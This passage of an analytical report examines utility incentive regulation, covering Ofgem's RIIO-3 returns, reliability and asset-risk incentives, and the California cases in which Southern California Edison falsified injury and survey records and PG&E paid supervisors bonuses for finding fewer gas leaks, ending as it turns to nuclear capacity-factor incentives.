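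Ofgem therefore adjusts allowances as it learns more. Where prices are uncertain, it links the allowance to an index. Where the price of a job is known but the number of jobs isn't, it pays a set amount for each one. Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Re-opener Applications 2025 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025) explains that such a "volume driver" gave companies immediate funding under RIIO-2 when they had to connect new customers. Where price and quantity are both uncertain, the company applies for money during the control through a "re-opener", and Ofgem assesses the need and the cost. Companies also have some small budgets that they must spend on a stated purpose or return, and they pass on costs that are entirely outside their control.

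A re-opener works like a small rate case, in which the allowance is set after a new review of costs. This protects customers from paying for lines that nobody builds, but it gives the company less to gain from cutting costs. Ofgem accepts that these mechanisms can make the control more complex and slow down investment. Because so much electricity spending is outside the opening allowance, RIIO-3 is closer to cost-of-service regulation for electricity than its name suggests. The gas controls look more like the textbook revenue cap.

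### What each sector may earn

Published figures for the permitted return vary depending on how much inflation they include. The Finance Annex to the *RIIO-3 Final Determinations* (2025) gives the overall return on three bases. The real return excludes inflation, and the nominal return includes it. The semi-nominal return, which Ofgem uses to calculate the cash that customers pay, includes inflation for fixed-rate debt but not for equity. The rate base rises with inflation to make up the rest.

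| | Electricity transmission | Gas transmission | Gas distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding at the outset | £10.7bn | £3.2bn | £14.8bn |
| Assumed share of debt | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| Return on equity, real | 5.70% | 6.12% | 6.12% |
| Overall return, real | 4.42–4.66% | 4.34% | 4.34% |
| Overall return, semi-nominal | 5.49–5.73% | 5.24% | 5.24% |
| Overall return, nominal | 6.60–6.85% | 6.52% | 6.52% |
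| Incentive range, points of return on equity | −4.24 to +6.63 | −0.68 to +0.59 | −1.05 to +0.52 |

Ofgem's overview, published the same day, gives slightly different semi-nominal figures, 5.18 percent for gas and 5.53 to 5.74 percent for electricity. The return on equity is higher for gas, partly because Ofgem assumes gas companies carry more debt, which makes shareholders' profits riskier. The overall return is still lower for gas because gas companies' debt costs less.

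The incentive ranges come from *RIIO-3 Final Determinations* (2025), a review by the economics consultancy Oxera, because Ofgem shows them only as charts. For electricity transmission, the maximum rewards and penalties on Ofgem's list of six incentives add up to +4.84 and −2.73 points. Oxera's range is wider, so it must include something else, perhaps the separate incentive for an earlier program of accelerated lines, which Ofgem left off its list. Either way, a transmission company could in principle double its return on equity, whereas a gas company's incentives change its return by about a point at most.

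### Paying for fewer power cuts

Transmission companies earn rewards or pay penalties based on "energy not supplied", the amount of electricity that customers would have used if the high-voltage network had not failed. The benchmark is 105 megawatt-hours a year for SP Transmission, 125 for National Grid, and 90 for SHET, which covers the north of Scotland. Ofgem set these benchmarks using each company's results in RIIO-1 and the first three years of RIIO-2, with no dead band around them.

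Power cuts cost customers an estimated £25,393 per megawatt-hour of electricity not supplied. Ofgem sets the price at 25 percent of this, or £6,348. If SP Transmission fails to supply 60 megawatt-hours in a year, it earns about £286,000, and if it fails to supply 205, it pays about £635,000.

Paying the company a quarter of the value can be enough to encourage worthwhile investment because the company also bears only a quarter of any extra spending near its allowance. Suppose a new switch costs £1 million and would save customers £2 million in lost power. The company bears £250,000 of the cost and earns £500,000, so it buys the switch. The two shares no longer match once spending is more than 5 percent from the allowance, where the company bears 10 percent of the cost or less and still earns 25 percent of the benefit.

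A year with no unsupplied energy would earn SP Transmission about £667,000, or 0.02 points of return on equity. The penalty is capped at 0.38 points, around 19 times as much, which the company would reach if unsupplied energy exceeded its benchmark by roughly 2,000 megawatt-hours. A blackout in a city drawing 500 megawatts would reach that amount in about four hours. A longer blackout would not increase the penalty under this incentive.

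SHET complained that the incentive was now essentially penalty-only. A consumer group wanted no reward at all, because good reliability has become normal. Ofgem kept the small reward, arguing that zero losses will be hard to achieve while the companies expand their networks so quickly. It also rejected National Grid's proposal to lower the maximum penalty to £20 million.

Companies can ask Ofgem to exclude exceptional events, but Ofgem assesses every claim, however small. This takes more work than the American formula for major event days, but it avoids the odd results of a statistical cutoff. National Grid asked to exclude power cuts that happen while it runs the network at higher risk to give engineers access. Ofgem refused, saying companies should manage such work without cutting anyone off.

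Ofgem says that the companies' average performance has been strong and that it doesn't expect any of them to reach the maximum penalty. The incentive may explain little of this, because engineers have designed high-voltage networks so that the loss of one line seldom cuts off customers since long before payments depended on reliability.

Most power cuts begin on local networks, where Ofgem runs a separate Interruptions Incentive Scheme. The scheme pays or charges each distributor based on customer interruptions and customer minutes lost, the British equivalents of SAIFI and SAIDI. Local networks have many more faults than transmission lines, so a single year's result is a better measure of the company's performance.

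### Where safety sits

None of the six financial incentives in electricity transmission pays companies for reducing injuries or deaths. Safety law and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace and public safety regulator, set the requirements, and Ofgem's job is mostly to fund the work.

The clearest case is gas distribution. Old iron mains crack and leak, and escaping gas can explode. The HSE's policy determines how much pipe companies must replace with plastic, and Ofgem includes the cost in their allowances. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Investor Call* (2025) described the gas distribution money as primarily for safety-driven pipe replacement and for keeping the network reliable. Part of the increase in funding between the draft and final decisions came from a change in HSE policy. Companies can also propose replacements that the HSE doesn't require, but they must show Ofgem that the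 benefits justify the cost.

Physical security works in a similar way. The government decides which sites are critical and, with its security advisers, recommends how to protect them. Ofgem provides the money and takes back whatever is unspent if a site comes off the list.

One RIIO-3 incentive is close to a safety incentive. Oxera's *Ofgem RIIO-3 Draft Determinations* reported a proposal to penalize gas distributors for the time they leave leaks unrepaired, and Ofgem's final decision includes a financial incentive for faster repairs. Ofgem presents it mainly as a way to cut methane emissions. The incentive depends on repair speed, not on the number of explosions.

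Under this arrangement, an HSE inspector can order work without first agreeing on the monetary value of an injury, and a gas company earns no bonus by hiding one. But Ofgem gives the company no financial reason to be safer than the law requires.

### Paying for lower asset risk

Ofgem puts a price on one kind of safety, based on modelled risk. Power cuts reveal neglected maintenance too late, so companies have also had targets for the condition of their equipment since RIIO-1. These targets now use the Network Asset Risk Metric.

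An asset's risk is its probability of failure multiplied by the monetary value of the consequences, including repairs, lost supply, environmental damage and harm to people. The result is in "risk pounds" (R£) to distinguish it from actual spending.

Take an old transformer with a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year, and suppose that a failure would do £10 million of damage. Its risk is 0.02 × 10 million, or R£200,000 a year. A new transformer in the same place, with a 0.2 percent chance, has a risk of R£20,000, so replacing the old one removes R£180,000 a year. Over 20 years that makes R£3.6 million, if the probabilities stay the same. (In practice they rise with age, and the companies' models allow for this.)

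Suppose the company plans to replace 50 such transformers at £2 million each. Ofgem sets a risk-reduction target of R£180 million and allows £100 million for it, including related work and project management. The unit cost of risk is the allowance divided by the target, or about 56p for each R£1.

At the end of the control, Ofgem compares the risk the company removed with the target. If the company replaced only 40 transformers, it removed R£144 million of risk, R£36 million less than the target. Ofgem takes back 56p for each R£1 of the shortfall, or £20 million, and can add a penalty. The company keeps no share of the £20 million it didn't spend, because its allowance falls by the same amount.

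Counting transformers would give the same answer in that case, but not if the company replaced 50 at quieter sites, where a failure would do only £5 million of damage:

| What the company does | Risk removed | Returned, by risk | Returned, by number replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the 50 in the plan | R£180m | 0 | 0 |
| Replaces 40 of them | R£144m | £20m | £20m |
| Replaces 50 at quieter sites | R£90m | £50m | 0 |

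An energy suppliers' group wanted Ofgem to return to simple targets for each type of asset, because the risk measure had become too complex. Ofgem rejected paying by volume, since that would cut the link between money and risk and work poorly for complicated projects, but it did replace the pure risk formula with a hybrid for RIIO-3. For projects involving one type of asset, Ofgem adjusts funding with a formula based on either risk or volume. If the adjusted allowance is too far from what the company spent, Ofgem reviews the project. It individually assesses projects that mix several types of asset, halfway through the control or at the end, because their costs don't follow any simple formula.

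The hybrid is a response to problems in RIIO-2. Ofgem had planned to multiply the risk shortfall by the unit cost and to review only clear outliers individually. Actual unit costs were often far from the expected ones, and an amendment during the control pushed more projects into individual review. Companies complained that they wouldn't know how much they would get until years after doing the work. Work on an asset whose failure would be very costly can greatly reduce risk for very little money, so a single average price doesn't suit all projects.

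Ofgem also has to trust a company's plan and data. It has excluded National Grid, the transmission company for England and Wales, from the main scheme for RIIO-3 because it had concerns about how the company chooses which equipment to replace first. It is instead funding National Grid's work through deliverables with tighter controls. Ofgem intends to require annual audits, on a sample of sites, of how consistently companies judge the condition of their equipment, partly because some of that judgment is subjective.

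The targets are still uncertain. SP Transmission's rose 37 percent, from R£10,455 million in the July 2025 draft to R£14,307 million in the December decision. The December figure is ten times SHET's target. Some of that gap may reflect different amounts of work, but the companies also use different methods, which Ofgem wants to standardize. In Ofgem's table of targets, the draft figures and the changes don't add up to the final figures for six of the eight local gas networks. Ofgem calls the targets indicative, and it planned to publish the final ones in May 2026, a month after the control began.

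### Why the model can be checked

Despite these problems, a network company can test the most important part of its model because it owns many similar pieces of equipment. If it has 10,000 transformers and gives each a 1 percent chance of failing this year, it should expect about 100 failures. If that estimate is right, the number will usually fall between 80 and 120. If 160 fail, the estimated probabilities are too low and the engineers can correct them. They can also compare old units with new ones, or one manufacturer's with another's, and repeat the tests next year.

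The consequences are harder to check. Most failures lead to a repair and perhaps a short outage, and companies have plenty of data on these. A fire that kills someone or a failure that blacks out a city adds a lot to the modelled cost, but such events are rare, so engineers have few cases from which to estimate their probability and cost. The money values are also conventions. Ofgem's value of £25,393 for a lost megawatt-hour is based on a one-hour interruption, and nobody knows whether a three-day cut costs 72 times as much.

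The measure is therefore best at ranking ordinary replacements. If the estimates of rare consequences are all off by the same factor, the ranking may still be right, but the total in risk pounds will be wrong.

### What the RIIO-1 accounts showed

RIIO-1 ended for the transmission and gas companies on 31 March 2021. Ofgem published a draft assessment of their asset targets in May 2022 and the final one in November 2025, more than four and a half years after the control ended. Ofgem's *RIIO-1 Network Output Measures (NOMs) Incentive Mechanism*, the page announcing the result, reports no funding adjustments, rewards or penalties for any company.

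The only disputed case was SP Transmission's work at Inverkip. The company had funding to replace equipment there but instead took part of it out of service. That removed the risk at lower cost, and the company was counted as having delivered more than it promised. Northern Gas Networks, a gas distributor in northern England, objected to the valuation. Ofgem agreed that SP Transmission should get no extra funding, since customers had already paid for the replacement, and valued the extra delivery at zero.

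Eight years of targets led to no payments in either direction, and the reason is unclear. The threat of losing money may have kept the companies to their plans. The targets may instead have required little more than the companies would have done anyway, or the rules may have allowed small differences. The result does at least suggest that no company neglected its planned replacements on a large scale. But because Ofgem found no large shortfall, the result doesn't show how Ofgem would treat one.

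### Did the companies earn too much?

Critics of RIIO say Ofgem set easy targets and customers paid for the resulting profits. In the RIIO-3 consultation, a consumer group pointed to consistent and systematic outperformance under earlier price controls. Ofgem agreed that network companies, as a group, had typically outperformed. It said that economic conditions in RIIO-1 could differ so much from its expectations that companies "could markedly outperform", and that customers lost out because nothing limited the gains.

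Companies are supposed to keep part of what they save by working more efficiently, so high returns alone don't prove that the targets were easy. But when companies as a group keep spending less than their allowances, generous allowances are a more likely explanation than exceptional management. Forecasts also had more time to go wrong under the eight-year controls than under the five-year ones that followed.

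Ofgem's main response was a limit on extreme returns, which it introduced in RIIO-2 and has kept. If a company's operating return on equity is more than 3 percentage points above the permitted level, it gives back half of the excess between 3 and 4 points and 90 percent of anything beyond 4. A transmission company with a permitted return of 5.70 percent that would otherwise earn 10.70 percent keeps 3 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 3.6 points of the excess, for a return of 9.30 percent. The same rule protects a company whose returns fall far below the permitted level.

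Other changes deal with particular sources of profit. Allowances for fixed-rate debt now include inflation, and Ofgem no longer raises the matching part of the rate base with inflation, so that investors aren't compensated for it twice. Transmission companies keep a smaller share of underspending. Ofgem says it also cut the companies' £33 billion spending proposals by more than £4.5 billion. This is weak evidence that Ofgem was tough, because companies that expect a cut can ask for more to begin with. The final allowances were also 18 percent higher than the draft allowances, after companies supplied more evidence.

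The incentive for major projects shows that the argument about easy targets isn't over. Ofgem generally judges whether a new line is early or late against the date the project has an even chance of meeting. On a £1 billion project, a company can earn £10 million for finishing on time, plus £20 million to £50 million for each year it is early, and it loses £10 million to £25 million for each year it is late. A company that is equally likely to finish a year early or a year late therefore gains £10 million to £17.5 million on average, without doing better than expected. Ofgem can also postpone the penalty by approving a delay for events beyond the company's control.

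Three respondents said the incentive was too generous. Ofgem replied that such complex projects carry some risk of delay for every company, and that rewards twice the size of penalties still make a fair bet. Finishing early can save customers large sums that they would otherwise pay to generators whose power the grid can't carry. Where Ofgem has an estimate of that saving, it bases the yearly reward on 30 percent of it. So customers may gain even if the company is overpaid.

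Ofgem calls the electricity package "asymmetrically tilted in favour of the TOs" (the transmission companies). Yet the Finance Annex assumes that risk is balanced across the whole control, so Ofgem did not reduce the permitted return for expected outperformance. The two positions are compatible only if the companies are likely to lose money elsewhere, for example because their cost allowances are tight. The companies say the allowances are tight and that the control exposes them to more bad outcomes than good ones. They also said the package would not attract investors, and Ofgem replied by citing Iberdrola's sale of €5 billion of new shares in July 2025, after the draft came out, when investors offered 3.8 times as much as the company sought.

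The limit on returns will probably do little to settle the matter. Two gas companies, Cadent and SGN, said they would not expect to reach the 3-point threshold, and Ofgem's own forecasts show no gas company reaching it. RIIO-2 seems unlikely to trigger the limit, which Ofgem takes as a sign that it set that price control well. But a transmission company could earn 8.6 percent every year, about 50 percent more than its permitted 5.70 percent, and still not trigger the limit.

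## Safety records that earned money and were falsified

Ofgem leaves workplace injuries to safety law, but California used financial incentives to reduce them. From 1997 to 2003, Southern California Edison, which supplies electricity to about 13 million people, could earn or lose money depending on how many injuries its workers reported. Two anonymous letters in 2003 led to an investigation, and the state regulator concluded that Edison had won its rewards with false injury records and false customer surveys. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the utility in the north of the state, had a similar problem with its gas leak records. It had paid bonuses to supervisors whose crews found fewer leaks.

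### Safety measures that can carry money

The usual measure of worker safety is the number of injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A company whose staff work 24 million hours and report 360 injuries has a rate of 360 × 200,000 ÷ 24 million, or 3.0. Under Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rules, American employers must log "recordable" injuries, which are broadly those that need more than first aid or keep someone from their normal work.

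Gas networks can also be measured by their leak backlog (the number of known leaks awaiting repair), their emergency response time (from a report of escaping gas to the arrival of a crew), and damage to pipes, which usually means "dig-ins", when someone excavating hits a gas line. SoCalGas, the gas utility for southern California, reports to the state on dig-ins, emergency response and the average time it takes to shut off the gas, and was still doing so in its *2025 Safety Performance Metrics Report*. A regulator could attach money to any of these measures, as Hawaii does to SAIDI.

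Some of these numbers are easier to improve dishonestly than others. A caller who smells gas knows when they phoned and when the crew came, and an excavation crew knows when it has hit a pipe, but only the company knows how many leaks it has found. Suppose a gas company must pay $1 million if it ends the year with more than 500 leaks in its backlog, and it has 510. It can avoid the penalty by repairing ten leaks, by reclassifying ten as harmless, or by having its crews survey less carefully in December. This plan offers no rewards, so removing rewards from a scheme does not remove the reason to falsify.

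### Edison's target for injuries

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) introduced performance-based ratemaking because it thought cost-of-service regulation had become too complex to work well. The CPUC's *Decision Regarding Performance Based Ratemaking (PBR), Finding Violations of PBR Standards* (2008) sets out the terms for Edison, which included rewards and penalties for reliability, customer satisfaction and worker safety. The safety benchmark was 13.0 injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours, with rewards below 12.7 and penalties above 13.3.

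The count included first aid cases, such as a bandaged cut or an iced knee, as well as recordable injuries. The larger number of cases was meant to make the measure steadier from year to year.

Edison collected $20 million in safety rewards for 1997 to 2000 and claimed another $15 million for later years. The commission's staff put the maximum safety penalty at $35 million over the seven years, or $5 million a year. If the maximum reward was the same size, Edison claimed the maximum every year.

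The estimated rates in this table assume 12,000 employees working 2,000 hours each. The other figures come from Edison's filings and the commission's decision.

| Year | First aid cases | Recordable injuries | Total | Estimated rate | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 511 | 702 | 1,213 | 10.1 | 13.0 |
| 1998 | 320 | 684 | 1,004 | 8.4 | 13.0 |
| 1999 | 227 | 586 | 813 | 6.8 | 13.0 |
| 2000 | 174 | 457 | 631 | 5.3 | 13.0 |
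| 2001 | 96 | 413 | 509 | 4.2 | 13.0 |
| 2002 | 72 | 299 | 371 | 3.1 | 9.8 |

Total reported injuries fell by 69 percent in five years, and more than half of the fall came from first aid cases. These figures should have looked odd, because small cuts and bruises are much more common than injuries that need a doctor. The commission's staff cited Heinrich's triangle, an old rule of thumb that there are about ten minor injuries for each recordable one. Edison reported fewer first aid cases than recordable injuries every year, and by 2002 only one for every four. The commission held that Edison should have noticed, but the numbers were in Edison's annual filings to the commission, which paid the rewards for four years.

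### How injuries went unreported

Edison never set up a system to collect all first aid cases, and it did not tell all its employees to report them. The manager who developed the safety measure testified that he had no clear definition of first aid in mind, although California's safety rules list 14 treatments that count. Edison reported 72 first aid cases for the whole company in 2002 and 49 in 2003. Its own investigators later found that one power plant, Mohave, had 185 cases in 2002 and 286 in 2003 that had never reached the company's central records.

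Edison also failed to log injuries that the law already required it to record. In 1999 the company's auditors found more than 100 injuries missing from its 1998 log. Edison had reported an 8 percent fall for that year, but the corrected figure was a rise of at least 4 percent. At the San Onofre nuclear plant, a review of about 100 injuries from 1999 found 30 in the wrong category, including 13 that should have been classed as recordable.

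Workers gave investigators several reasons for not reporting injuries. Some thought aches and strains were part of the job or wanted to "tough it out", some feared discipline for the unsafe act that had hurt them, and many mentioned bonuses. Edison's Results Sharing bonus program for staff used recordable injuries as its safety goal. By 1999 a union member could earn up to about $3,600 a year from it, compared with $400 when it began. Some groups also had safety bonuses that they earned together, or that grew during a streak without injuries, so a worker who reported a sprain could cost colleagues money.

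Supervisors had similar motives, since a high injury count could hurt their pay and performance reviews. Some advised injured employees to treat themselves or see their own doctor, or let them record lost time as sick leave or vacation. The Los Angeles Times' *Edison argues for lower fine* adds that safety managers at San Onofre pressed doctors to close wounds with adhesive strips instead of stitches, because California's rules classify an injury as recordable if it is stitched but as first aid if it is closed with strips. The rate plan counted both kinds, but Edison didn't collect first aid cases properly, so the switch could keep an injury out of the calculations for both the staff bonus and the company's reward.

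It is less clear that the rate plan caused the under-reporting. Results Sharing began in 1995, two years before the plan, and Edison's investigators concluded that employees and managers cared mainly about Results Sharing. But union witnesses testified that practices at San Onofre changed soon after 1997, with looser criteria for recording injuries, intimidating interviews after accidents, and discipline for workers who reported them. The union had a stake in the case, since it wanted a $10 million safety program from it, but the CPUC noted that Edison did not deny that these things had happened, only that they had much effect on the results. At a minimum, the plan paid the company for low injury numbers, which gave managers a reason not to question them.

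### Benchmarks built from the company's own records

The commission lowered the safety benchmark to 9.8 in 2002 and 8.6 in 2003, each time using Edison's most recent seven years of data. The updates were meant to keep the target demanding, but they also put the false records into the benchmark.

The commission didn't calculate the effect, so this is an inference. If the rate was 13.0 in 1995 and 1996 and then followed the estimates in the table, it averaged 8.7 from 1995 to 2001, almost exactly the 2003 benchmark. The decline Edison reported therefore seems to account for nearly all of the tightening.

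Suppose a company's true injury rate is always 13, but it starts reporting 10. At first it earns rewards without improving. Each false year lowers the seven-year average that sets its benchmark by 3 ÷ 7, or about 0.4, so after seven years the benchmark is 10. Reporting 10 then earns nothing, and the company can keep earning rewards only by hiding more injuries each year. If it returns to honest reporting, its rate of 13 brings a penalty, and an honest new manager would have to explain an apparent 30 percent jump in injuries.

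Edison's records for 1987 to 1993 had also missed first aid cases, which made the first benchmark lower, and so harder to beat, than it should have been. If a company always misses the same share of injuries, the errors roughly cancel out. A false improvement comes from missing a growing share, and nobody could say how much Edison's had grown. By the rough estimate in the table, Edison would have lost its 2002 reward only if it had failed to report about 770 cases, and the known gap at Mohave was 185 cases. The staff wanted the maximum penalty for every year, arguing that Edison should not benefit from having spoiled the evidence. The commission took back the rewards but called a penalty too speculative.

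### How unhappy customers dropped out of the survey

Edison's other falsified measure came from telephone surveys. An independent company, Maritz Research, called customers who had recently dealt with Edison and asked them to rate the service from 1 to "5+". The benchmark was 64 percent of ratings at 5 or 5+. Each point beyond a 3-point dead band was worth $2 million, up to $10 million a year. The final score was the average of four departments' scores.

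Maritz was independent, but Edison supplied the phone numbers. In the planning department, which designs connections for new houses and other building work, employees left out the numbers of customers who seemed unhappy or scrambled the digits. Some put in the number of a relative, a colleague or a customer they could trust to give top marks. Planners also "sold" the survey by telling customers, sometimes at every meeting, that anything below a 5 counted as a failure. Meter readers could skew the results more easily, because Maritz surveyed only customers for whom they had pressed a button on their handheld device, which they were supposed to do after any memorable conversation.

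Edison argued that none of this had much effect on the scores. In 2002 it sent Maritz 83,791 orders, and Maritz completed surveys for 1,357 of them, or 1.6 percent. A planner would therefore have had to alter about 62 records, on average, to change one survey.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't rule out manipulation, because removing unhappy customers before the sample is drawn raises the happy share in a random sample of any size. Suppose 700 of 1,000 customers are happy and planners remove 60 of the unhappy ones. The happy share rises from 70 to 74.5 percent (700 ÷ 940). The size of the effect depends on the proportion of unhappy customers removed. In 2002 Edison could not find an innocent explanation for 7,694 of the records that Maritz had rejected, about 9 percent of the orders it sent. That would be enough to matter if most were deliberate, but nobody knows how many were.

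Edison's better argument came from a statistician it hired, who pointed out that if cheating had inflated the scores, they should have dropped when Edison stopped the practices in 2004, and they did not. The commission rejected his analysis because scores in planning had risen by 20 to 30 percent after 1996, even though about half of the experienced planners retired that year and the workload began to grow. It also dismissed a field test in which pressing customers for high scores made no difference, because the test used single phone calls from strangers, whereas the planners had known their customers and had their own bonuses at stake.

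The commission had good reason to discount the field test. Its argument that cheating alone explains the rise is weaker, because the replacement planners were hired largely for their communication skills and may have pleased customers more than the engineers they replaced had. Either way, the records were too unreliable to justify a reward.

### Edison's account and the staff's

The first anonymous letter reached an Edison senior vice president in March 2003. It alleged that planners were giving the survey company wrong numbers and that managers knew. Edison's auditors began a review two days later and concluded that any problems were inadvertent. A second letter in November made more serious allegations. Copies also went to state regulators, according to the Los Angeles Times. Edison then hired outside lawyers, notified the commission in March 2004 and extended its investigation to injuries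 and reliability.

By the end of April 2004, Edison's team had interviewed about 258 employees. The company fired one person, suspended seven and reprimanded eleven. Its June 2004 report found that at least 36 people in the planning organization had engaged in deliberate misconduct, and that others probably had too. At the hearings, Edison said the falsification was limited to some offices and "certain employees".

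The commission's investigators, who took statements from at least 40 employees and reviewed hundreds more, thought the misconduct was much wider. Several planners said managers had told them in meetings to do what they had to do to get good scores. Edison replied that only a handful of the hundreds interviewed had accused senior managers, and that the managers denied it. At a hearing in January 2008, its chief executive denied that senior management had "turned a blind eye".

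The commission mostly sided with its staff. It found that falsification was pervasive in the planning organization, and that some managers had encouraged it while others failed to investigate. Some of the strongest evidence came from Edison's own inquiry, in which a former vice president told the company's lawyers that he knew of specific cases and was sure every planner had at some time "slipped a digit" in an unhappy customer's number. He said he had never reported the problem to his superior.

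Edison and the staff were closer on injuries. Edison agreed that its safety data were inaccurate and offered to give up all $35 million in safety rewards, but it argued that the measure had been flawed from the start because no company of 12,000 people could record every minor injury. The staff answered that Edison had accepted the measure and had a duty to give the commission accurate figures. In a 1999 review, Edison had proposed leaving the safety scheme unchanged, and the commission had agreed.

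### The $146 million

Edison proposed to pay or give up $51.9 million, and the staff's recommendations came to as much as $306 million. An administrative law judge's ruling in October 2007 would have cost the company $237 million including interest, by the Los Angeles Times' count. The commission settled on less in September 2008, and CPUC (2008), its press release, gave the total as $146 million:

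| Part | Amount |
|---|---|
| Refund of customer satisfaction rewards | $28.0 million |
| Refund of safety rewards | $20.0 million |
| Refund of staff bonus money collected from customers, 2003–2005 | $32.7 million |
| Customer satisfaction rewards claimed but not paid | $20.0 million |
| Safety rewards claimed but not paid | $15.0 million |
| Fine, paid to the state | $30.0 million |
| Total | $145.7 million |

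Only part of the headline figure was punishment. Edison had never received $35 million of it, and it refunded $80.7 million to customers. The fine was less than 4 percent of Edison's 2006 profit. The judge had recommended a $40 million fine, but the commission reduced it because Edison had reported the problem and cooperated, and a harsher fine might discourage other companies from doing the same.

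The commission wanted the fine to make false reporting very risky, but the risk also depended on the chance of discovery. Edison would have kept all $83 million of the rewards it claimed if nobody had found out. Discovery cost it those rewards, the $30 million fine and the $32.7 million in bonus money that it had already budgeted for its staff. On these figures, leaving aside interest, legal costs and damage to its reputation, a company could expect to profit from false claims if it put the chance of discovery below about 57 percent. Edison's scheme ran for six years before the first letter.

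The CPUC's *Decision Adopting the Performance-Based Ratemaking Phase 2 Settlement Agreement* (2009) approved a settlement of the remaining issues. Edison credited customers with $4 million, gave up a net $2 million in reliability rewards, and agreed not to propose any new incentive for safety or customer satisfaction until after its 2015 rate case cycle. It kept the $8 million it had earned for reliability from 1997 to 2000. An anonymous letter in 2004 had alleged that employees were manipulating reliability figures too, but Edison maintained that the figures were sound, and the commission never ruled on this.

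### PG&E's bonuses for finding fewer leaks

PG&E's leak bonuses were part of its internal pay system. Supervisors earned them when their crews found fewer leaks and kept repair costs down, according to a San Francisco Chronicle investigation quoted by Mistake Bank (2012), a blog. Three employees complained to senior executives and the board, and an internal audit in April 2008 concluded that the bonuses encouraged crews to produce inaccurate surveys. PG&E dropped the bonuses in 2007 or 2008 (accounts differ). PG&E (2011) acknowledged that field employees had raised concerns in April 2007, and that an audit had found inspections and leak surveys logged as complete but never carried out.

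Crews could also find a leak and then understate its urgency. Utilities grade leaks by urgency, with Grade 3 the least urgent. Newkirk (2008), a PG&E employee, complained in a fax that a standard company report encouraged supervisors to downgrade leaks to Grade 3 instead of repairing them. CBS News' *PG&E Memo Says Downgrading Leaks Could Cut Costs* described a March 2008 company summary suggesting that downgrades could save nearly $5 million. PG&E said the document was for observing trends and that the company had not intended managers to disregard risks. PG&E (2012) told investigators that senior managers shut down the report the day they learned of it, in April 2008, because supervisors might think it acceptable to downgrade leaks without a proper check. The company could find no formal announcement to its staff.

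PG&E then tested its old surveys by sampling five of its divisions. Commission staff reported in CPUC (2010) that surveys as far back as 2004 "were not effective", and the company had to survey every division again. Consumer Federation of California's *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds* reports that the average number of high-priority leaks found each year rose nearly tenfold after the bonuses ended.

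Some of that rise came from extra surveys. PG&E (2011) told the federal pipeline regulator that it had brought forward surveys planned for 2011 and 2012 and finished them by April 2010, on top of its routine work. The extra surveys might double or triple the number of leaks found in a year, but they would not increase it tenfold. Better training and procedures probably account for much of the rest, which means that crews had been missing leaks. It is unknown how many they missed because of the bonuses and how many because of poor training.

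In September 2010 a PG&E pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. According to the California Senate's *Gas Safety Retrospective*, the National Transportation Safety Board blamed poor quality control when the pipe was installed, a safety program that failed to find the defective section, and a slow emergency response. PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the gas. The official investigation did not name the bonuses as a cause. The pipe belonged to the high-pressure transmission system, but the Consumer Federation describes the bonuses as covering the distribution system, which brings gas to homes.

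### What made falsification possible

At both companies, the people who stood to gain from a low injury count also produced it. An injured worker decided whether to report a sprain, a supervisor decided how to record it, and both could lose a bonus because of it. Edison hired an independent firm for its surveys, but employees chose whom the firm could call. A regulator who wants independent measurement therefore has to examine how the data are first collected, because an outside firm brought in later can only count what it is given.

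The second condition was that a low number could reflect either safety or underreporting. A utility might report few leaks because its pipes are sound or because its crews search carelessly. PG&E's reported leaks rose when it began searching properly, so an incentive based on the number of leaks would have penalized the company for improving. SAIDI is less vulnerable to this problem because customers notice when their power fails, though they don't keep the official total.

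Two cases, both from California, can't show how often falsification happens, and the two companies may have been badly run. But neither falsification required an elaborate conspiracy. Edison's under-reporting involved workers who didn't want to let down their colleagues and supervisors who wanted a clean record, and almost every large employer probably has both.

### Whether audits and whistleblowers are enough

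Supporters of performance incentives can point out that employees exposed both schemes and that Edison's customers got their money back. They might argue that with good audits and whistleblower protection, a regulator can keep the incentives and remove the fraud.

Edison's experience gives little reason for confidence in internal audits. The company's auditors reviewed its injury log in 1998, 1999 and 2001, and San Onofre's in 2000. They found serious errors, but Edison went on claiming safety rewards. The auditors did not learn that first aid cases were part of the rate plan until the company's later investigation. At San Onofre the misclassification lasted five years, although the audit, law and workers' compensation departments all knew of the dispute. Internal audits can find errors, but someone must then be willing to give up the money. An auditor who reports directly to the regulator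 would remove that obstacle but would still start from the company's records, which would not show an injury that a worker treated at home.

Whistleblowers did better, but they were slow. Edison received its first letter in the seventh year of the scheme and dismissed it. Neither letter in 2003 was about injuries, and the problems with injury reporting came to light because Edison chose to widen its inquiry. In an employee survey that the commission cited, 62 percent said fear of retaliation would stop them from reporting unethical behavior. The 2009 settlement awarded no money to whistleblowers, although the commission said it might consider doing so in a future plan. The cases on record are also a biased sample, because they are the ones in which someone spoke up.

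A regulator can check a safety record more reliably when it can repeat the measurement. For gas leaks, it can send a second crew over a random sample of streets and compare the leaks they find with the company's count, much as PG&E did in its five divisions. A supervisor who knows this may happen has less to gain from a careless survey. This works because the gas is still leaking when the second crew arrives. Past injuries are harder to check because they heal, and the commission concluded that nobody could reconstruct how safe Edison's workers had been from 1997 to 2003.

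## Nuclear plants: rewards for output and the safety regulator's objections

Electricity output is harder to falsify than an injury count, because meters record every megawatt-hour that leaves a power plant. Many American states have paid utilities more or less according to how much electricity their nuclear reactors produced. The main worry was that a utility could earn its reward, without falsifying anything, by running a reactor that it should have shut down for repairs. In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, published a draft policy on the problem.

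### Paying by capacity factor

A reactor's capacity factor is its output as a share of the most it could produce. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running at full power all year would produce 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so one that produces 6.13 million has a capacity factor of 70 percent. Refueling, repairs and breakdowns account for most of the gap.

State regulators cared about capacity factor because uranium is cheap. When a reactor stops, the utility has to burn more expensive fuel or buy power. Under ordinary cost-of-service regulation, customers pay the difference unless the commission reviews the outage and finds the utility at fault. Under a formula based on capacity factor, the utility pays a fixed share of the difference, usually without a review.

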